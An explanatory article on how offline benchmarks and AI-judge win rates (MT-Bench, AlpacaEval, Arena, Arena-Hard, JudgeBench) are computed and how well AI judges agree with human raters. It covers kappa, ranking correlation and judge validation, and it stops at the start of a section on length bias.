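# Reliability of offline benchmarks and AI-judge win rates for evaluating aligned language models

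## How fixed-answer tests, AI-judged win rates and regression checks work

Offline evaluation tests a language model on a stored set of prompts, without live users. Teams that build AI assistants use it mostly to decide which of two versions of an assistant is better, such as the results of two training runs, or a new version and the one it is due to replace. Paying a large number of people to try both would answer the question fairly directly, but it is slow and expensive. Most teams therefore rely on cheaper methods. They run tests with known answers, have another AI model judge the assistant's replies, and rerun old tests to see whether the new version has lost an ability.

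The two versions usually differ in their post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, after which it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on example answers and then often apply preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that a scoring model standing in for people rates highly. Researchers call the result an aligned model, in the fairly narrow sense that it follows instructions and gives the sort of answer people like. A model can be aligned in this sense without being safe or honest.

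Post-training can greatly change an assistant's answers in ways that older tests hardly measure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing LLaMA-13B, which had only the first stage of training, with Vicuna-13B, which the same researchers had made from it by further training on conversations. Both models could answer a multiple-choice question on what happens when the US central bank buys bonds (the money supply grows). When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on borrowing costs, prices and jobs. A multiple-choice test would miss this difference because it can score only the answer to the first question.

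### What each instrument produces

A fixed-answer benchmark is an offline test whose questions have known correct answers or whose answers can be checked by a program. The best-known example is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GSM-8K contains arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks that are scored by running the model's code against test cases. The result is the percentage of correct answers, and scoring doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of the writing.

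An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. It produces either an average score or a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. A capability regression check reruns earlier tests on a new version of a model and lists how the scores changed. For example, coding might be unchanged and arithmetic down three points.

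Offline benchmarks and AI-judged win rates are overlapping categories. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by where the prompts come from (a stored set or a live source) and by what counts as success (a known answer or a preference). MMLU uses stored prompts with known answers, and a weekly programming contest uses fresh problems with known answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the two most familiar AI-judged benchmarks, use stored prompts and preferences, so they are also offline evaluations. As with other stored prompts, theirs can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them.

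### MT-Bench: a score out of ten

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second depends on the first. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A mathematics question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, asks for f(2), and then asks for the value of x where f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model can use its first answer to answer the second turn.

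In the usual form of the test, the model answers the first turn, then receives the second and answers that. GPT-4 then reads the conversation and scores each answer out of 10. The result is the average of 160 scores, two for each of the 80 questions. In the original study, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. When a team compares two versions of a model, a gain of 0.1 in the average is 16 extra points across the 160 answers. That could come from one more point on each of 16 answers or from fixing three or four bad ones.

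The judge can also compare two models directly. It sees one question with both models' answers and picks a winner or declares a tie. AI judges have a position bias, meaning they tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. Direct comparison is better for small differences, which single scores may miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores scale easily, though they may drift if someone changes the judge.

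The researchers designed some of the prompts around failures they had seen in the judge. When they split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply, so they put the full conversation into one prompt. Errors in grading mathematics were harder to fix. The researchers took ten mathematics questions, judged each in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, 6 when told to solve the problem before grading, and 3 when it first solved the problem separately and was then shown that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the results suggest that any judge could be misled by reading a confident wrong answer before working out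 its own.

### AlpacaEval: a win rate against one opponent

AlpacaEval, which a Stanford group released in 2023, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model instead of scoring them out of ten. Its 805 instructions come from five existing collections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group chose the instructions to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford assistant.

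The tested model answers all 805 instructions, one turn each. Software pairs every answer with the baseline model's answer to the same instruction and randomises which of the two comes first. The judge reads the instruction and both answers and names the better one with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. Before it produces a token, the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the current version of AlpacaEval records those probabilities where the first version recorded a plain choice. If the judge puts 80% on the tested model's answer, that instruction counts as 0.8 of a win. The win rate is the average:

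win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over all x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

Here m is the tested model, b the baseline, x an instruction, z_m and z_b the two answers, and f the judge's probability of preferring z_m. A model compared with itself gets a win rate of exactly 50%. Swapping the two models turns a 70% win rate into 30%.

The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, as both baseline and judge. Its default metric is now a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, which largely explains why so many people have used it.

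A miniature version with five made-up prompts shows what the average does:

| Prompt | Judge's probability of preferring the tested model |
|---|---|
| Make an email to a landlord more polite | 0.90 |
| Plan a weekend in Lisbon | 0.85 |
| Explain inflation to a ten-year-old | 0.80 |
| Find the bug in a short program | 0.55 |
| Work out a child's medicine dose from body weight | 0.10 |

The probabilities add up to 3.20, and dividing by five gives a win rate of 64%. (Counting plain choices, as the first version of AlpacaEval did, would give four wins out of five, or 80%.)

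The 64% win rate doesn't measure how much better the tested model is. A probability of 0.90 reflects the judge's confidence, so a small but obvious improvement in tone can count for more than a large improvement that the judge is unsure about. The win rate also doesn't show which prompts the model won. A model that scored 0.64 on every prompt would have the same win rate as this one, which won on manners and holiday plans and lost on the medicine dose. The formula weights all five prompts equally, though a parent would not. The preferences come from one AI model following one set of judging instructions, used in place of the preferences of all the assistant's users. The comparison is also purely relative, so the judge would still divide 100% between the two answers if both gave the wrong dose.

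Statistical error matters less with a full-size prompt set. With these five prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 15 points, so 64% is hardly distinguishable from 50%. With the same spread of probabilities over 805 prompts, it would be about 1.2 points, and most standard errors on AlpacaEval's first leaderboard are between 0.7 and 1.7 points. But the standard error measures only the variation due to which prompts are in the set, so it can be just as small when the judge is consistently wrong.

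### Arena: votes from people

Builders of AI-judged benchmarks check them against human judgments, most often the votes on a website called Arena. It opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two models labelled A and B, and can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it chooses which two models appear, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million votes. Under its current policy, Arena (2026) waits for at least 1,000 votes on a model, and typically more, before listing it.

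Different visitors see different pairs, so a simple win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena deals with this through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise wins and losses into one strength score for each competitor. If model m has strength s_m and model n has strength s_n, then:

probability that m beats n = 1 / (1 + e^(s_n − s_m))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can then rank two models that were never compared directly, using their results against shared opponents. Chiang and colleagues also had the platform show closely matched pairs more often, because those results were the most uncertain, and corrected for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

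The formula assumes that one number per model is enough. If model A is better than model B at code but worse at poetry, their scores can only combine the two skills in whatever proportion voters happened to ask for them.

The same formula helps a team interpret win rates against a baseline. Suppose the new version beats the baseline 64% of the time and the old version beats it 60% of the time. Without comparing the two versions directly, the team can estimate that the new one would beat the old one about 54% of the time, if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. That is only a slight advantage, though a four-point gap on a leaderboard can look like clear progress.

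Arena is too slow and costly for a team to consult after each training run, so teams use AI judges instead. Arena is also an imperfect measure. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features more than qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

### Arena-Hard: Arena's prompts without the voters

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built an offline test from Arena users' prompts. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. Software grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below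 5. They picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a test of 500 prompts.

The judge works out its own solution before comparing the two answers. It then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so that a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. The judge sees each prompt twice, with the answers in both orders, for 1,000 judgments per model. The baseline in the original study was GPT-4-0314, from March 2023. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the judgments into scores, but because every model faces the same opponent, the scores rank models in the same order as their win rates would. The fit is more useful on Arena, where opponents vary. Finally, the researchers resample the judgments at random many times and recompute the scores to see how much they vary.

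Li and colleagues chose hard prompts to tell similar models apart, and measured this by the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Among the 190 pairs formed by 20 well-known models, MT-Bench separated 22.6%, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and Arena-Hard 87.4%. MT-Bench's low share is a weakness for a team comparing two versions of a model, which are usually nearly alike. The team also needs the ranking to be correct, and a biased judge can separate two models with great confidence while ranking the worse one higher. AlpacaEval's documentation acknowledges the same limitation of choosing prompts for their statistical power.

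### What the judged benchmarks measure and what they omit

All of these benchmarks are meant to measure which answers people prefer to general chat requests. Their creators were fairly open about what this leaves out. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "largely neglects safety", and added that honesty and harmlessness also matter in an assistant. They also pointed out that accuracy, relevance and creativity are combined into a single score. An assistant could therefore become more charming and less accurate while keeping the same score.

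AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model, because the instructions may not represent advanced use, the judge tends to weigh style above content such as factual accuracy, and the test doesn't measure the harm a model could do. The documentation also notes that checking the judge against human raters does not establish that a win rate against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models. This caveat is important because most studies of AI judges test the judge and assume the win rate is a valid measure.

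Li and colleagues acknowledge that Arena-Hard contains only single-turn conversations in English, and that their seven qualities may have tilted the prompts toward technical subjects. For a team whose users mostly want help with letters, or write in Hindi, those gaps could matter more than any refinement in the scoring.

The word "aligned" makes these omissions easy to miss. In June 2026 the table in Wizwand's *SOTA LLM Alignment Evaluation benchmarks and papers with code*, a tracker of published results, had three rows, two for AlpacaEval 2 and one for Arena-Hard. All three rows measure chat preferences and none measures safety, which a reader might expect "alignment" to include.

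### Which judged benchmarks are still in use

AlpacaEval no longer appears to be maintained. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest official leaderboard file dates from 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier model from 2026. OpenTrain lists the last code change as 9 August 2025. The evidence for MT-Bench is older and weaker. Its code is part of LMSYS's *FastChat* software package, and as of May 2025 the top news item on the project page was still from March 2024. Arena-Hard looks similarly dated in at least one public record, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, where the ten highest-scoring models are all from 2024.

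Researchers still report these benchmarks. In June 2026 Wizwand listed 73 results for MT-Bench, with the latest update only days old. Its *Instruction Following Evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0 (test)* includes post-training methods from February 2026. Many of the entries are for small open models, where the benchmarks appeal to researchers because they can compare a new training method with earlier papers that reported the same score. But keeping scores comparable means keeping the same judge and baseline. In July 2026 the evaluation toolkit EvalScope still offered AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo in both roles and without length control, so its win rates measured how a 2023 model rates a new assistant against a 2023 baseline.

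For the strongest commercial models, composite indexes are a more current reference, and they include AI-judged comparisons. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, computes its Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1 in November 2026) from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. One of these evaluations, AA-Briefcase, makes up 15% of the total and consists of 91 tasks from simulated business projects. In each task, the model works through source files for up to 500 steps and submits documents. Part of the grade comes from a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The rest comes from pairwise comparisons, in which an AI judge sees two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

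The method is recognisably based on MT-Bench and Arena, with some fixes. The judge for each comparison comes from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit bias toward any one model family. The rating formula is a variant of Bradley-Terry that also accounts for the quality of the judge. It produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, which the company converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points on the 100-point index.

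Preference between two answers therefore decides only part of that 15%. Language models also do other grading in the index. For example, they check long answers against a list of criteria or decide whether an open answer matches the known one, which is closer to marking an exam than to picking the better of two answers. Four evaluations with a combined weight of 40% rely on test suites, a grading server or programmed checks. Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, in which a panel of AI judges compares work products from 44 occupations, but reports the result separately from the current version of the index.

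An index like this is a coarse tool for the team comparing two versions. Raschka (2026), who records the scores in a public gallery of model designs, points out that a difference between two totals cannot show which design choice caused it, since training data, post-training, reasoning settings and tool use can all affect the scores. Totals from different months may also differ because the index changed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of its evaluations, dropped one and reweighted the rest.

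## How often AI judges agree with people

A win rate from an AI judge is useful only if the judge prefers roughly the same answers as people do. The best-known evidence that it does comes from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues had six models, from LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4, answer all 80 MT-Bench questions. They asked 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to each compare pairs of anonymous answers for at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

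On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, counting only comparisons in which each side picked a winner. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%. The second-turn figures are within four points of these.

Excluding ties discards much of the evidence. Of the study's 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater, both picked a winner in only 859. Judging from the published percentages, the two agreed on about a third of the other 484. Some of those 484 counted as ties only because GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, so excluding ties makes an inconsistent judge look more reliable than it is. In a second test, on 3,000 votes from Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with voters almost as often as GPT-4 did when ties were excluded (83% against 87%), but was ten points behind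 when they were included (54% against 64%).

GPT-4 could agree with raters more often than they agreed with each other (85% against 81%) without judging better than they did. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. Agreement between individual raters is therefore a fairly easy target. An appendix to the study gives a harder one. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual raters 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell short of this by 5 points without ties and 15 with them.

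Raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 also read its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but people may also defer to a fluent explanation. The study can't separate these two possibilities, because raters who had agreed with GPT-4 never saw a case for the other answer.

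### Subtracting chance

Two people who flipped coins to choose between answers would agree half the time, so 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two raters actually agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by luck alone. To find p_e, we multiply the two raters' rates of giving each possible verdict and add up the products. If people prefer the first answer in 90% of pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will agree with them 90% of the time. But p_e is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

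For the 2023 figures, chance agreement is roughly 50% with two possible verdicts and 33% with three. Without ties, GPT-4's kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. With ties, it is (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. The same calculation for agreement among the human raters gives 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them. The same experiment can therefore be reported as 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.70 or a kappa of 0.49, and readers could rate the judge quite differently depending on which figure they see.

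In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers on three collections of labelled answer pairs, including the MT-Bench votes, and gathered about 541,000 judgments (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, and their kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. According to the paper, a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of only about 0.48.

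Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for MT-Bench, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and even a chance rate of one half would give 0.70. The rest of the gap appears to come from ties. Their raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies about 65% agreement with ties included. Including ties therefore accounts for about 20 of the 37 points, and subtracting chance accounts for about 17, though the split would shift somewhat if the true chance rate is not one third. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but a team should also check that both numbers cover the same comparisons.

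That 65% is almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. The two studies handled answer order differently, so the comparison is rough, but agreement with the MT-Bench raters seems to have barely increased in three years, even though models have become much better. Disagreement among the raters must be part of the reason, but not all of it, since always siding with the majority would have given a kappa of about 0.7. Perhaps the judges and the raters have different thresholds for calling a tie, which would be hard for any judge to learn from the answers alone.

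### Closely matched models

When Zheng and colleagues sorted their results by how unequal the two models were, agreement between GPT-4 and people, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Almost anyone can tell GPT-4's answers from LLaMA-13B's. An average over all pairs hides this pattern, which matters for development because a team choosing between two versions of one assistant is usually comparing closely matched models, where agreement is about 70%.

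A simple calculation shows what 70% can do to a win rate. Suppose the judge agrees with people at a rate a, and its disagreements are random, so that they are equally likely whichever answer people prefer. Then:

judge's win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (people's win rate − 50%)

When the two verdicts are equally likely, 2a − 1 is also the kappa, so kappa is the fraction of the real lead over 50% that shows up in the judge's win rate. If people prefer the new version 55% of the time and a is 0.70, the judge will prefer it 52% of the time. It would take about 400 human votes to distinguish 55% from an even split, but about 2,400 judge verdicts to distinguish 52%, which is three times the size of AlpacaEval.

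The formula probably underestimates a good judge. It counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake, but some come from voters who clicked carelessly or had unusual tastes. A judge that picks what most people would prefer can show a larger lead than individual votes do. But the formula overestimates a judge that systematically favours one of the two versions, because that judge's errors don't cancel out.

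*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five AI judges with 4,000 human votes from Arena in 2025. The votes covered answers from nine leading commercial models of that year. The judges were newer models, and each judged the same answers in both orders. Kappa with the human votes ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a median of 0.22.

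These figures understate agreement because of how Han and Kim counted ties. They kept only votes in which the person picked a winner, but they let the judges declare ties and counted each tie as a disagreement. Excluding those ties, and assuming that voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with people about 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 63%. GPT-4 reached 87% on Arena votes in 2023, when the models being compared ranged from Dolly-12B to GPT-4. The drop is about what the 2023 pattern would predict for models closer in quality, so it doesn't necessarily mean that judges have become worse.

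A single Arena vote is an unreliable standard for grading an AI judge. Han and Kim cite an analysis that Arena's team published in September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 recent English comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Either the voters were often careless or idiosyncratic, or the twelve judges share preferences that people don't. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus (2026)* argues for the second explanation, saying that judges may agree because they all respond to the same surface features.

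Han and Kim's results give some support to the first explanation. The three cheapest judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons they decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But when Han and Kim added up the votes for each pair of models, which reduced the influence of individual voters, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. The data include only one vote per comparison, so they can't be used to determine how much each explanation contributes.

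### Preferred answers and correct answers

Using pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong avoids the problem of noisy voters. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from existing collections of difficult questions whose answers a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, discarded questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

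When one model writes both answers, their style is about equal, so a judge can't simply reward the more polished writing. The errors are also hard to spot, because a strong model made them on questions it could sometimes answer correctly. But the model that wrote the answers is at a disadvantage when it judges them. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own.

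The early scores were low. With the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, GPT-4o got 56.6% of the pairs right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.3%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, got 75.4%. Tan and colleagues described GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but this is too harsh given their scoring rule. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if it contradicted itself. Random guessing would therefore score 25% if the judge guessed again for the second order, and 50% only if it kept its first guess.

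Overall, judging was about as hard as answering. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying questions itself and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude's two scores were almost identical. But Claude solved 88% of the coding problems and picked the correct program only 64% of the time, while GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75% against 59%). A team whose assistant mostly writes code should therefore be wary of choosing a judge for its programming ability.

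By 2026 the best judges had nearly mastered the test. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement with the correct labels of 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the same study, ten points above its 2024 result, but the two scores aren't comparable, since the 2026 figure comes from a single judgment per pair. A selection of their results shows how differently the two kinds of label treat the same judges:

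| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench raw agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.44 | 83.1% | 0.65 |

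GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench, although they were released almost two years apart. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4's kappa is about twice GPT-4o's. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This drop reflects MT-Bench more than Llama, because neighbouring ranks on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, so ranking 5th there means little.

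JudgeBench also helps check the earlier point about ties, since none of its pairs has a tie as the correct label. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o's 66.7% agreement should give a kappa of 0.33, close to the reported 0.31. With no human ties to drop, the large unexplained gap between expected and reported kappa mostly disappears.

Agreement with preference labels measures whether a judge shares people's taste, while agreement with correctness labels measures whether it can find the mistake. A judge could do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with Arena voters more often than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but Han and Kim didn't test this. JudgeBench keeps style equal, so it doesn't test the case that should worry a team most, in which the wrong answer is also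 better written.

JudgeBench compares single answers, but assistants often fail over several turns. *RankJudge (2026)* extends the approach to pairs of conversations about a source text, with one conversation in each pair deliberately made worse. The ratings of the 21 leading judges it tested spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, and several openly available models ranked above commercial ones. Current judges are therefore not interchangeable, even if the best of them score close to the maximum on JudgeBench.

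### Getting the ranking right

Teams often care more about which model is better overall than about any single verdict. An AI judge can rank models well even when its individual verdicts are unreliable, because random errors cancel over hundreds of prompts. AlpacaEval's rankings, for instance, match Arena's far better than individual verdicts match individual human votes.

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. It is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the same order.

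*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the models with Arena's. Forty of the judges were ten language models, each asked in four ways, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to give each answer a single quality score. The highest tau was 0.83, from Qwen2.5-72B. Even this judge ordered about 166 of the 1,953 pairs of models differently from Arena's voters. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, level with GPT-4o.

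Judges that did better on single answers weren't always better at ranking models. Gera and colleagues explain that ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across models as well as how many it makes. Suppose people prefer the new version of an assistant on 55 of 100 prompts and the old one on 45, and a judge gets 30 of the 100 wrong. If 16 of the errors fall on prompts that the new version won and 14 on prompts that the old one won, the judge gives the new version 53 wins, close to the 55 that people gave it. If the split is 20 and 10, the new version gets 45 wins and loses. Agreement is 70% in both cases, so the team couldn't tell from the agreement rate that the second judge would choose the wrong version.

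*LLMs Judging LLMs (2025)* works out when an imperfect judge can still rank models correctly. If answers are simply good or bad, a judge that is better than chance will give a higher score to a model with more good answers, as long as it makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model. With three or more grades, equal error rates no longer guarantee the right order. For example, a judge grading from 1 to 3 might give every model's middling answers a 3 instead of a 2 and grade all other answers correctly. A model with only middling answers would then average 3 and beat a model with 60% excellent answers and 40% bad ones, even though the second model's true average is higher (2.2 versus 2). This is one reason to be careful with average scores such as MT-Bench's.

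High correlations also depend on the ranked models differing clearly in quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models with 12 judges. When GPT-4 Turbo compared answers in pairs, its rankings correlated above 0.9 with Arena's. The study then tested only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out any that Arena couldn't reliably separate. Almost every judge did much worse on these pairs. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 25 points for models about 40 rating points apart, which means about one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. At that rating gap, people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

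Gao and colleagues mention that these benchmarks are often used to compare successive versions trained from the same starting model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers usually validate judges in conditions quite unlike model development. A correlation of 0.95 across models of every size is good evidence that a judge can sort strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can distinguish between versions of a model trained a week apart.

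On Han and Kim's nine strong models, agreement with people depended heavily on the judge. Tau was 0.89 for both Flash-Lite and Haiku, 0.67 for Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. People had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models, and Flash-Lite and Haiku each picked the same favourite in 22 of them. 25 verdicts per pair were enough to do this, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Here at least, the judges' verdicts were less noisy than individual votes.

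Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem for the other judges. Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the human favourite in 8 of the 23 pairs at any sample size up to 100, and Luna failed in 16. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its failures. The ranking covers only nine models, so the exact values of tau deserve little weight. But choosing a suitable judge mattered more than collecting more verdicts from an unsuitable one, and a team would have needed human votes to tell whether its judge was suitable.

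### Checking a judge before using it

When there are no human labels, a second AI judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In Han and Kim's data, Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree removed most of the mistakes, leaving 7 right out of 8, but it also left 15 pairs with no conclusion. Comparing Flash-Lite with Haiku caught no mistakes, because each made only one and it was the same one. Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

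Norman and colleagues propose a more formal check, which they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report how far the judge's choice of the first answer departs from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same pairs, with stored responses turned off.
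4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge repeats itself almost perfectly, check its position bias before calling it reliable.

The last step is needed because a judge can be consistently wrong. A team that chose its judge only by how consistently it repeated its own verdicts would have picked Qwen 3 8B, one of the worst available. Qwen 3 8B had the study's highest consistency score for MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias.

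The protocol requires few resources and would catch several of the problems described above, but it doesn't require human labels from the team's own task. Bavaresco (2025), a study of judges on 20 evaluation datasets, recommends having such labels before using a judge on any particular task. The protocol also doesn't test the judge on closely matched models, where agreement is lowest, or check whether the judge's errors favour one version. A team could do both by collecting a few hundred human comparisons between two recent versions of its own assistant, with more than one person voting on each. It could then check whether the judge picks the same overall winner as the voters, and which version benefits when the judge disagrees with most of them.

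Collecting more human votes would not fix the problem already noted with Arena, that people may reward surface features over accuracy. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench partly for this reason. If raters and the judge share a weakness, they will often make the same mistakes, and those mistakes will count as agreement. A high kappa with people is a reason to expect a judge's win rate to predict which answers people choose. Showing that those answers are good requires separate evidence, from pairs with known answers or from experts with enough time to check.

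## Experiments on length, style, answer order and self-preference

An agreement rate measures how often a judge and people agree, but it doesn't show what caused the judge's errors. To find the cause, researchers run controlled experiments in which they take a pair of answers, change one feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, and check whether the verdict changes. If a judge starts to prefer an answer after researchers pad it with repetition, the padding is the likely reason, because nothing else changed.

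The method suits some features better than others. Answer order is easy to isolate because swapping two answers leaves every word intact. Length and style are harder to isolate because a longer rewrite may also be clearer or duller than the original. Researchers can't isolate authorship this way. A judge receives only text, and Zheng and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to make one model's answer read like another's without changing its quality. Studies of self-preference therefore compare matched answers instead.

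The experiments also need a standard for what counts as an unbiased verdict. Some researchers build pairs of equally good answers, so that the right verdict is a tie and any consistent preference counts as bias. Others compare the judge with people and count only the preferences that people don't share. If people favor padded answers as much as the judge does, the judge is biased by the first standard but not by the second.

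### Length

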